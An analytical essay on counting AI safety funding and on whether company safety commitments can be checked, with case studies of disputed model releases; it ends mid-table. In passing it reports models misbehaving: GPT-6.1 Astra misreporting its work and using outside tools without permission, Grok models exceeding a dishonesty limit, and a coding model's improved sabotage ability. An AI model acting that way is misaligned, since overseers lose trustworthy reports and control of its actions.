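The Alignment Project is larger, and its funding records are more complicated. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, runs it to fund outside research on alignment. The UK government launched it in July 2025 with "over £15 million" from a coalition that included Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) also lists £5 million in Amazon cloud credits, but does not make clear whether the £15 million includes them.

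In February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* states clearly that £12 million in additional funding brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. OpenAI announced the same contribution in dollars, as a $7.5 million grant. By August, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the first round had awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects.

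| Announcement | Figure | Added naively (£m) | Added correctly (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025: launch | Over £15m | 15 | 15 |
| July 2025: Amazon cloud credits | £5m | 5 | 0 |
| February 2026: additional funding | £12m | 12 | 12 |
| February 2026: new total | £27m | 27 | 0 |
| February 2026: OpenAI's part, from the government | £5.6m | 5.6 | 0 |
| February 2026: OpenAI's part, from OpenAI | $7.5m | 5.6 | 0 |
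| August 2026: grants awarded | Over £27m | 27 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **97.2** | **27** |

The naive total is 3.6 times the correct one. The zero for cloud credits assumes that the £15 million already includes them. If it doesn't, the correct total is £32 million, but it would still be better to list the credits separately, because Amazon sets the price of its own computing and a £5 million credit may cost it much less than £5 million.

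AISI names 16 supporters of its £27 million fund, including itself. Each could truthfully say in its annual report that it backs a £27 million fund, and a reader who added up those reports would get £432 million. One of the 16, Renaissance Philanthropy, is also helping to administer OpenAI's grant. If it reported the money it handles as money it gives, OpenAI's £5.6 million would appear under both OpenAI and Renaissance Philanthropy.

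Money that a funder expects to give should also be counted separately. In February AISI expected to open a second round of applications in the summer, but by August it described a similar programme in 2026 as "unlikely". Anyone who had already added another £27 million to a total would have had to subtract it.

### Public money announced more than once

The Alignment Project is also a case of a government announcing the same safety funding twice. In the UK government's press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, ministers said that some £27 million "will now be made available", but £15 million of that had already been announced the previous July. The release mentioned that the project had begun the summer before, but a reader would need the earlier release to find out how much of the money was new.

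Budgets create a similar risk because ministers often announce the contents early. On 23 October 2026 the British government announced a package of AI measures ahead of the Budget on 28 October. The package included an additional £120 million for AISI and £100 million for a national AI biosecurity laboratory, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. HM Treasury published its own account, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), a day later. A tally with one entry from these announcements and another from the Budget would count the £220 million twice. Early announcements are ordinary political practice and need not mislead anyone, as long as the person counting uses the Budget as the only record.

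The total for the same package depends on which items count as AI safety. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) adds the listed items up to £621 million, of which £415 million goes to four security programmes. Some of those programmes protect the country against cyberattacks in general, including a £70 million centre for finding vulnerabilities, so £415 million is probably too high for AI safety in the narrow sense. OpenAI and Anthropic are also to provide up to £200 million in resources for the biosecurity laboratory. Adding that to the government's £100 million and reporting a £300 million public investment would be wrong, because the £200 million comes from companies and is a maximum rather than a guaranteed amount.

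### Whether the money is new

Climate negotiators have argued for decades over what counts as new money. The 1992 UN climate convention requires richer countries to provide "new and additional" money to help poorer ones, but it does not define the phrase. Some donors have counted only what they gave beyond the UN's foreign aid target of 0.7% of national income. Others have counted any increase over a chosen past year. A country that gives little aid can pass the second test much more easily, and under either test a government can describe its money as additional without saying what it would otherwise have spent.

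The baseline matters just as much for AI safety. If a government spent £60 million on its AI institute last year, had already planned £80 million for this year, and now announces £100 million, the increase is £40 million over last year's spending but only £20 million over the existing plan. If £15 million of that came from another safety programme, safety research as a whole gains only £5 million over the plan. To judge the "additional" £120 million for AISI, readers first need to know how many years it covers and which earlier plan it adds to.

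The test shows why the 2024 change to the wording of OpenAI's commitment mattered. If existing safety work across the company counts towards the 20%, OpenAI might be able to meet the commitment by relabelling compute it was already using.

### What funders need to publish

A funder can prevent most of these errors with two or three sentences, such as "Company A will pay Fund B £2 million in cash during 2027. This is part of the £10 million that Fund B announced in May. Company A gave the fund £1 million in 2026 and had no earlier plan to give more." These sentences give the payer, amount, period and baseline, and link the payment to the earlier announcement. Fund B should also publish one table of contributions that separates cash from credits and shows how much each funder has pledged, committed by contract and paid.

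Commitments of compute also need a unit and a yearly schedule, such as a number of hours on a named type of chip in each quarter. Companies may object that their total compute is a trade secret, but a company can promise an absolute quantity, which reveals little about the total. If it prefers to promise a percentage, it can show the total to an auditor in confidence and publish the auditor's finding on whether it delivered that share. OpenAI could still do either for its 2023 commitment before the four years end in July 2027.

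## Checking whether a commitment could be shown to be broken

OpenAI's 20% pledge had a number and an end date, yet outsiders still can't tell whether the company is keeping it. Many AI safety commitments have neither a number nor an end date. A useful test of a commitment is to name in advance an observation that both the company and its critics would accept as showing a breach. If nobody can think of one, the commitment is not falsifiable, and readers learn nothing from a later report that the company kept it. The observation has to be named in advance because, once a dispute begins, the company has a reason to read its own words narrowly and its critics have a reason to read them broadly.

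The September 2026 promise to hire an auditor passes this test, because a signatory that has no contract with an auditor on 1 January 2027 has broken it. The 2023 White House promise to set up a programme for detecting insider threats also passes, because a company with no such programme is in breach. An outsider would struggle to find that out, but the test doesn't cover access to evidence. A commitment can also pass without being valuable. For example, a promise to publish one blog post a year about safety would pass.

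### Wording that prevents a verdict

Verbs of effort, such as "work toward", are the easiest defect to spot. The second commitment in the July 2023 White House text is to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments". A company that held one meeting has worked toward it, so only a company that did nothing would be in breach. In the same paragraph, companies commit to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for shared standards. That part is falsifiable, because a company that belongs to no such forum has broken it.

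Many commitments depend on a threshold that nobody has defined. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of 12 companies and found that most describe dangerous capabilities in terms such as "meaningful uplift". Uplift is the extra help a model gives to someone trying to cause harm, and the frameworks do not define how much is meaningful. OpenAI defined its threshold for AI that improves itself more exactly, as a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months. Google DeepMind once gave "2x" as an example of how much a model would have to speed up AI research, but later removed the figure.

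A commitment can also fail to set a minimum for what counts as keeping it. Companies promised the White House that they would offer bug bounties, which reward outsiders who report flaws. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* treated OpenAI's exclusion of problems with its models as a failure to keep this promise. But the article also quoted the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, who said that even a bounty excluding many such problems "arguably complies", and the promise can be read either way. Similarly, companies promised "significant attention" to whether models can copy themselves. Meta told Transformer that it did not test for this specifically but did test for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor. The promise is too vague to determine whether that was enough.

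If a commitment has no deadline, a company that has done nothing can always reply that it has not finished. The White House commitment on marking AI-generated audio and images sets no deadline for developing a watermarking system. It is also circular, because it covers systems that a company introduces "after the watermarking system is developed". Read literally, it would never require a watermark from a company that never finished its watermarking system.

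If a framework doesn't name the person or body that decides, nobody can show that the wrong person decided or that no one did. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils. According to Stelling and colleagues, version 3.0 refers only to an "appropriate governance function". But naming the decision-maker is not enough. OpenAI makes its leadership responsible for all final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk, so almost any decision the leadership makes complies with that rule.

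Some commitments apply only when the company judges that a condition is met. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the second version of that year's commitments, has companies test for biological, cyber and other risks "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". The first version, from July, had no such condition. A company that skips the biological tests can now answer that it considered them irrelevant, and a critic would need its internal records to show otherwise. The second version, from September, also makes information sharing subject to "contractual obligations", which companies can write into their own contracts.

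Exit clauses tied to competitors make a commitment depend on what other companies do. Before revising its policy in 2026, Anthropic had written that if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a harmful scenario, so the release of a similar model elsewhere could take Meta's own model below the threshold. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes it as generally sensible to measure how much risk a model adds to some baseline. But when the baseline is a competitor's model, each company can cite the others to justify its own risks, and standards can fall without any change to the written commitments. Anthropic's clause included a partial check, because the company promised to acknowledge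 the overall level of risk and press the US government for regulation if it used the exit, and outsiders could have seen whether it did.

### Empowering trust and safety teams

In the seventh White House commitment, companies "commit generally to empowering" trust and safety teams, which deal with the misuse of a company's products. It is hard to find an event that both sides would accept as a breach, even among those that look like obvious candidates.

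Suppose a company commits to empowering its safety team and then dissolves it. The company can reply that it moved the members into product groups, where they have more influence. If it halves the team's budget, it can point to software that now does part of the work. If managers overrule the team and release a product anyway, the company can say that it empowered the team to give advice and never promised it a veto. These replies might be true or might be excuses, and we can't tell which from the commitment, because it doesn't set a baseline for measuring an increase in power or specify what the team should have power over.

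Wang and colleagues had to invent a test to score companies on this promise. They looked for public documents in which a company identified such a team and showed that it had adequate resources, authority over risks, or both. Only Google and Inflection passed, partly because their teams' assessments were part of the product launch process. Their test is much better than the original wording, but "adequate" is still open to dispute. No company had agreed to the test either, so one that failed could fairly object that it had never promised to meet that standard. A promise not to launch a product until the team had signed off would have avoided the problem.

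### Which models the White House commitments cover

A company can also escape a clear duty if the duty doesn't apply to the model in question. Where the July 2023 commitments mention particular models, they cover only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text gives GPT-4, Claude 2 and others as examples of that frontier. The September version instead sets the threshold at the signatory's own best model.

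The word "current" in the July text is ambiguous. It could mean the frontier in July 2023, as the list of named models suggests, or the frontier on the day of each new release. For example, suppose a single score could measure a model's power, and that the best model in July 2023 scored 100 and the best released model now scores 200.

| New release | July text, frontier fixed in July 2023 | July text, frontier on release day | September text |
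|---|---|---|---|
| Leader whose best model scores 200 releases one at 210 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| The same leader releases a cheaper model at 150 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Follower whose best model scores 120 releases one at 150 | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Small developer whose best model scores 50 releases one at 80 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Leader with an unreleased model at 250 releases one at 210 | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

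The last column also depends on reading "current" as the day of release, although the September text has the same ambiguity. The September change extended the duties to companies behind the leaders, but it also created the gap in the bottom row. The July text compares a new model with released models, while the September text compares it with any model the company has produced. A company that keeps its strongest model for internal use could therefore release the most powerful product on the market without taking on the duties.

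The September commitments have the same eight headings as the July ones but a different scope, although lawyers at Akin Gump described them as "mirroring" those of July. It is unclear from the September document whether it replaced the July text for the first seven signatories. Both versions also rely on the phrase "overall more powerful" without explaining how to measure it. If a new model writes better code than its predecessor but does worse at biology, the company and a critic could disagree about whether any of the testing duties apply.

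### Obligation, precision and delegation

Vague wording is only one of the ways in which a commitment can be weak. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, separated three properties of international agreements that people often run together:

- **Obligation** is the extent to which a rule legally binds the parties.
- **Precision** is the extent to which the rule defines, without ambiguity, what they must do.
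- **Delegation** is the extent to which the parties have given a third party, such as a court, authority to interpret and apply the rule.

Each can vary independently of the others. The lowest level on their scale for precision is for rules where it is "impossible to determine whether conduct complies", which also describes a commitment that fails the test above.

The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War agreement on security and cooperation in Europe, is a well-known case of fairly precise wording without legal obligation. The governments made clear that it was not a treaty by specifying that nobody could register it as one with the United Nations. Company safety policies can also be precise without being legally binding. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a rule xAI published in August 2025 against deploying any model that lies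 more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Anyone with the test result can compare it with the limit. But when xAI published the rule, no AI safety law required the company to follow it, and xAI alone decided which models the rule covered.

| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Low | Mostly low | Low |
| xAI's 50% rule, as published in 2025 | Low | High | Low |
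| California's frontier AI law, in force since 2026 | High | Low on what a framework must contain | Moderate |

California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, but leaves most of the content to the companies. Courts can impose the fines, but no independent body routinely checks whether a company followed its framework, so delegation is moderate. The law has also made frameworks like xAI's more binding. Stelling and colleagues caution that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear, and a vague framework makes this harder to determine.

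Imprecise law works quite well when courts or similar institutions have the authority to interpret it. The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, bans conspiracies "in restraint of trade", and courts have worked out over many cases what those words cover. Similarly, a judge decides after the fact whether someone's driving was reckless. Abbott and colleagues point out that where such institutions are weak, the people a vague rule is meant to govern usually end up interpreting it themselves. Voluntary AI commitments are in that position. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds that AI laboratories have no forum in which they must justify their safety decisions. Vague wording is therefore a bigger problem in a voluntary pledge than in a statute.

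Making a commitment legally binding can also make it less precise, because a company that can be fined for breaking its own rules has a reason to write rules that are hard to break. Gallagher, who writes from the perspective of the Midas Project, a group that tracks companies' safety policies, reports that Anthropic published a separate, thinner framework to comply with the California law. Its more detailed policy remained voluntary.

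### The case for open wording

Drafters often have good reasons to avoid precision. The science is unsettled, and the White House text describes model evaluation as "an open area of scientific inquiry". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that they could not rule out that further testing would show a model had crossed a threshold. A rule with only two outcomes, "crossed" and "not crossed", does not cover such a result.

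Strict rules can also distort the judgement they depend on. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because the alternative was a costly slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result, but his account is still a serious objection to thresholds with severe consequences, particularly when the company measures its own systems.

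Fixed thresholds go out of date quickly. The models that the White House named as the frontier in July 2023 are far behind today's frontier, so on the fixed reading the commitments now cover many small, cheap models that nobody had in mind. When California's governor vetoed a stricter AI bill in 2024, he wrote that any regulatory framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself", according to a California Assembly analysis.

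Some test results are sensitive, as are some details about security against theft. A report on how close a model came to designing a weapon could help someone complete the design. The White House text therefore lets companies leave out results on dangerous capabilities when disclosing them would be irresponsible.

Parties also sign vague agreements, and Abbott and colleagues describe the imprecision as usually deliberate rather than the result of bad drafting. A loose first agreement can lead to a tighter one. For example, governments signed a general convention on protecting the ozone layer in 1985 and a precise protocol two years later. This doesn't show that most vague agreements become more precise, and Abbott and colleagues note that the level of legalization in whaling regulation stayed roughly constant.

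Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, has said that the California law is arguably stronger for not being prescriptive. Gallagher summarises his reasoning as being that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so technologists should lead. Ball told 80,000 Hours that his larger worry is that society will "lock ourselves in to some suboptimal dynamic". He was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and has since joined OpenAI, as The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* reports, so his employer now has an interest in the question.

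His argument is persuasive about statutes, because a legislature that wrote today's best test into law could leave companies running an obsolete one for years. But his argument doesn't justify vagueness in companies' own frameworks, which they can revise whenever they like. If technologists should lead because they understand the systems best, they are also best able to choose a number and explain it. Gallagher accepts that policymakers probably shouldn't write the technical standards and suggests a third option, modelled on financial accounting, in which an independent expert body writes them under a regulator's supervision.

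### Flexible commitments that outsiders can still check

A company can fix the procedure and leave the threshold adjustable, so that it doesn't have to predict in 2026 which tests will matter in 2028. It might commit to testing every new model for biological risk, having a named committee decide on the results, and publishing the decision by a set date. The threshold would appear in a dated schedule, and the committee could change it whenever the science changed if it published the old figure, the new one and its reasons. Releasing a model without the committee's decision would be a breach, and so would changing the schedule without explanation.

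Parts of this arrangement already exist. Stelling and colleagues report that Naver, a South Korean technology company, specifies an evaluation every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. California requires a developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Signatories of the EU code must review their frameworks at least once a year and record how and why they changed them. Zhu (2026) argues in *Silent Revision* that an explanation is not enough, because a company can give a general reason for a revision without identifying each promise it altered. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and state whether it strengthened or weakened the commitment. Google DeepMind would then have had to list the removal of its "2x" figure.

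Other vague wording can be fixed in similar ways. A company can promise that before release it will either commission outside tests or publish its reason for not doing so, rather than promising tests "as appropriate". It can state in advance what it will do if the results are inconclusive, for example that it will apply the stricter safeguards until a further test settles the matter. If the details are sensitive, it can show them to an auditor in confidence and say publicly that it has withheld them.

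A company with an adjustable threshold could still raise it each time a model came close, publish a dated reason every time, and never break its commitment. Outsiders could see the pattern in the record, but only someone outside the company with the authority to refuse a change could stop it.

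## Model releases that tested the wording

Four model release decisions between August 2025 and September 2026 left enough public evidence to compare what a company had written with what it did. Critics accused the company of breaking its own safety framework in three of them, and OpenAI cancelled a release in the fourth. Much of the criticism came from the Midas Project, which is a party to the disputes, so the companies' own frameworks and system cards are better evidence where they exist.

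### GPT-5.3-Codex and long-range autonomy

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. A table lists each threshold's capability, associated risk and safeguards in separate columns. For a model that reaches High in cybersecurity, the safeguards column includes a requirement for "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". This means the company should have protections against the model itself acting harmfully before many of its staff use the model.

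That entry has no further condition. The dispute is about the phrase "in conjunction with" in the risk column beside it, where OpenAI describes two risks. One is that attackers could use the model to scale up cyberattacks. The other is that a model able to get around OpenAI's monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk, which OpenAI wrote could happen "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. A model has long-range autonomy if it can carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

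OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026 and for the first time treated a model as High in cybersecurity. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company said it was "activating the associated safeguards". It described extensive safeguards against misuse, including refusal training, automatic monitoring of conversations and identity checks for people who often use the riskier functions. It had much less to report on misalignment. It had monitored internal use for five months, but the monitoring could not stop a harmful action as it happened. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". (A Safeguards Report is the document in which OpenAI sets out its case that the safeguards are sufficient.)

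In a note in the same card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy, but it also had no robust test for it and relied on proxies. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that internal experts had confirmed this judgement.

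The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework and therefore SB 53, the California law that requires developers to follow their frameworks. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". In April 2025, ten months before the dispute, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* listed misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use as a consequence of a High rating in cybersecurity, with the qualifier "probably". This outside reading agrees with the critics', though less confidently, and is more useful evidence than either side's statements because nobody was yet arguing about a release.

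The framework contains support for both sides. In OpenAI's favour, staff are supposed to choose safeguards by working out how a risk could arise, and the misalignment risk in this row arises only with long-range autonomy. Against OpenAI, another table lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims the company can make to show that it is safe from a misaligned model. Under that table, OpenAI would have to argue in a Safeguards Report that the model lacked autonomy, and could not skip the report for that reason. The second argument is stronger because OpenAI itself, when it wrote the framework, made autonomy a question for the Safeguards Report.

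It is also possible that OpenAI never firmly took on the duty the two sides were arguing about. The safeguards column is headed "guidelines", and Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) had argued months earlier, in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, that the framework doesn't commit OpenAI to any particular protection.

The evidence on whether the model had long-range autonomy is mixed. The US government's testing centre saw it make progress on hard cyber tasks over tens of hours of work, and OpenAI's own tests in simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the security firm Irregular found in its *Model Evaluation* that the model completed none of the firm's multi-stage attack scenarios and "consistently failed to maintain coherent reasoning across multiple stages", which supports OpenAI's argument that the model lacked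 such autonomy. Apollo Research, another outside tester, found that the model was better at sabotage than earlier models when told to attempt it. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rest on a model's inability to do harm, which include OpenAI's argument from lack of autonomy.

OpenAI also applied different burdens of proof to the two capabilities. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. For autonomy, it treated the lack of evidence as a reason not to require the safeguards. If it had used the cybersecurity standard for autonomy too, it would have needed to rule out long-range autonomy, which is difficult without a robust test.

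An auditor with only the public documents could conclude that OpenAI had not shown it met the entry as written, and that it published its narrower reading only when it released the model. The auditor could not establish a breach, because the framework does not define "large-scale" and the card does not say how many staff used the model. On OpenAI's reading, the auditor would also need a measurement of long-range autonomy that nobody could yet make reliably.

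California has not publicly settled the question. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and Gallagher, writing after 20 March, reports no action by the state. OpenAI promised to state its meaning more explicitly in future versions of the framework. In May 2026, it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) on how its practices fit the California law and the EU code, and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. In August, OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework for more capable models, but did not mention the disputed entry.

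OpenAI may not be able to rely on the autonomy condition for much longer. In July 2026 it described an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. During limited use by staff, the model behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed, and it paused access while it strengthened the safeguards. It would be much harder to argue that such a model showed no sign of long-range autonomy.

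### Grok Code Fast 1 and the 50% limit

xAI's honesty rule of August 2025 looked much easier to check. Its condition for deploying a system was "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", in the wording that *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes. xAI calculates the rate as the share of questions on which a model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. A model that dodges a question therefore doesn't raise its rate.

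About a week after publishing the rule, xAI released the coding model Grok Code Fast 1. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, almost 22 percentage points over the limit.

Gallagher summarises xAI's justification as a claim that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. xAI's claim in the card was weaker. It wrote that it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general-purpose assistant, so the results "do not currently pose serious concerns". It never mentioned the threshold or said that the model was exempt. Its claim was about how dangerous the model is, and a company can believe a model is harmless and still have promised not to release it. In the same card, xAI wrote that people could use the model for general chat, and gave this as its reason for running most of the Grok 4 safety tests on it.

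Gallagher criticized the decision, arguing that the risk of losing control may be greater with a coding model because it takes actions as well as answering questions. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects instead to the test, which it says "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". If so, releasing a model that scored 71.9% may not have put anyone in much danger. But xAI had chosen the test and the limit, and could have changed either before the release.

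This is the easiest of the four cases to audit, because an auditor only has to compare one number from the rule with one from the card. The quoted rule refers to system deployment and has no exception for coding models. The release was a breach unless xAI had written an exception elsewhere in the framework, and the card would have been the obvious place to cite that exception.

Later Grok models show that even a numerical limit leaves room for argument:

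- **Settings:** Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* gives that model a dishonesty rate of 47% when it reasons before answering and 63% when it doesn't. The same model passes or fails depending on a setting that the quoted rule does not specify.
- **Version of the test:** The contents list of xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* has a section on "MASK-Rectified" where a reader of the rule would look for MASK.
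- **Corrections:** xAI published the first version of xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) on 12 August and corrected the MASK result five days later.

Gallagher also reports that xAI released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just under the limit. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but presumably means a dishonesty rate.) A result so close to the limit is meaningful only if xAI chose the settings and the version of the test before running it.

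### Gemini 3 Deep Think and "material increase in performance"

The public evidence is thinnest for Google and comes from Gallagher, whose organisation put the questions to the company. Gallagher says Google's framework commits it to evaluations when a model update includes "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that uses more computing time on hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. After a follow-up question, the spokesperson added that Google had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these supported releasing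 the update.

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a separate model card, seven days after the update. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think was already running on the new model, so people spent those seven days using an unannounced frontier model while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor. The timing makes this plausible but doesn't prove it on its own, because a company can improve a mode and finish a new model in the same month.

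The two scores also don't isolate the effect of the update, because they compare the updated Deep Think with the standard Gemini 3 Pro instead of the previous Deep Think. Part of the gap may already have existed before February. The scores also measure abstract puzzle solving, which is a different ability from helping someone build a weapon. Google could reasonably have decided to count only performance increases on dangerous tasks, but the quoted clause refers to performance in general.

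In the replies Gallagher reports, Google didn't dispute that the increase was material. Its first reply was about which model the old evaluations covered. If Deep Think did run on Gemini 3 Pro, someone still has to decide whether a new mode of an old model counts as a model update. A model given much more time to think can do things it couldn't before, so tests of the standard mode may miss these new abilities.

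The Midas Project asked about publication, but the quoted clause is about running evaluations. If the second reply is accurate, Google may have kept this commitment without publishing anything. An auditor could tell from the scores that there was a good case for new evaluations, but not whether Google had run the right ones or which model they covered. The auditor could settle both questions with a dated evaluation report that identified the exact model.

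### GPT-6.1 Astra and a bar nobody outside can see

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, confirming that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had regressed from its predecessor in two areas (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). It was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

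OpenAI gave something up by making this decision, since the model was only days or weeks from release and could do more of a difficult task without help than OpenAI's earlier models. That makes the decision better evidence of a working standard than a statement of principle would be. It is much less clear which standard OpenAI applied, and at least three are possible.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company defend a dangerous model by showing "sufficiently minimal indications" of behaviour such as deception. But the framework is about severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that misreports which files it edited does far less harm than that, although the same behaviour could matter in a more dangerous setting.

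Another candidate is the requirement for "stronger evidence of aligned behavior" that OpenAI announced in August without giving a pass mark. The third is an internal check, which OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes as a "blocking alignment evaluation process" that Astra and similar models go through before staff use them. There may also be a separate check before public release.

In her reasons, Jain didn't name any of these as the deciding rule. Her comparison with the previous model suggests a relative standard, under which a new model must not behave worse than the last one, but the word "bar" suggests a fixed standard. A model can pass one and fail the other. Suppose the previous model deceived users in 2% of tests, the new one does so in 3%, and the fixed limit is 5%. The new model would fail the relative standard but pass the fixed one. These numbers are invented because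 OpenAI's explanation to the Journal included no figures.

If a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards for that level. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra models might have reached it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company kept its largest training run on hold, continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls, and restarted the large run on 28 August. If "might have reached" is enough to trigger the rule, as it was for GPT-5.3-Codex at the High level, OpenAI had to specify the Critical safeguards before continuing the smaller runs. If the rule requires a firm finding, it did not yet apply.

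An auditor could confirm that OpenAI cancelled a planned release and gave safety reasons, but not that it kept a particular commitment. The test scores, the pass mark in force before the tests and a record of who made the decision would be enough to check whether it did. Without them, a progress report should record the decision once, as a cancelled release, and not credit it to any commitment.

### Which kind of problem each case was

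| Case | Problem | Question in dispute | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | Unclear scope | Do tests of the standard model cover a more powerful mode? | The exact model behind the mode, and dated evaluations of it |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Unclear trigger | Does a High cybersecurity rating require misalignment safeguards without long-range autonomy? | A ruling on the text, the scale of internal use and a reliable test of autonomy |
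| Grok Code Fast 1 | Clear rule, reinterpreted | Can a company disregard the limit for a model it considers low-risk? | Any exception that xAI had written before the release |

Some critics would put GPT-5.3-Codex in the bottom row because OpenAI added a condition that was not in the safeguards column. The earlier outside reader's "probably" is a reason to leave it where it is, since someone with no stake in the release had already expressed some doubt. But OpenAI wrote the ambiguous text, chose the reading that required less of it, and explained that reading only in the card for the model that benefited.

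GPT-6.1 Astra does not belong in the table because OpenAI did not cite a rule that readers could interpret narrowly or broadly. If OpenAI released its next model with the same two faults, outsiders could not cite any text to show that the standard had changed.

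## Tracking commitments that are rewritten or withdrawn

A company can rewrite its published safety rules. Anyone who then counts only the commitments in the current version will miss any the company has withdrawn, and may mistake a weaker replacement for a new commitment.

A small example is Anthropic's March 2025 amendment to its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the safety framework it first published in 2023. Under the heading "Iterative Commitment", the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) lists a new general commitment to reconsider the company's danger thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards. The same entry withdraws an earlier commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time the company developed models at the current one. Anthropic's (2026) web page listing the policy's versions mentions the new commitment but not the withdrawn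 one. Someone counting commitments from the web page would therefore add one to the total, even though the log shows no net change.

### Keeping a version record

A version record consists of a copy of every text, the dates of each change, and a mark beside each clause. The copies should be the original files. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, warns that its plain-text copy of the *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* may omit footnotes and tables. In the 2025 version of that policy, a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor moved ahead without them. The record also needs the dates each version was published and took effect, because the gap between them shows how much notice outsiders had.

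The easiest way to compare the clauses is to ask what would breach them. A clause is *kept* if the same conduct would breach both versions, even if the words differ. It is *narrowed* if the company may now do something that would have breached the old version, and *widened* if the new version forbids something the old one allowed. A *moved* clause is now in another document or has changed status, for example to a recommendation. A *dropped* clause is in no current text. An *added* clause has no predecessor.

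### What happened to Anthropic's commitment to pause

Version 2.2 of the RSP, in force from May 2025, paired each dangerous capability with the safeguards it required. If Anthropic could not implement those safeguards immediately, it could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. Failing that, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights. It would also "pause training" of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the commitment to pause dates from the first version of the policy.

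On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this text with version 3.0, which it called a comprehensive rewrite. The table compares seven commitments from version 2.2 with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and adds two that had no direct predecessor. It covers only part of the policy.

| Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Mark |
|---|---|---|
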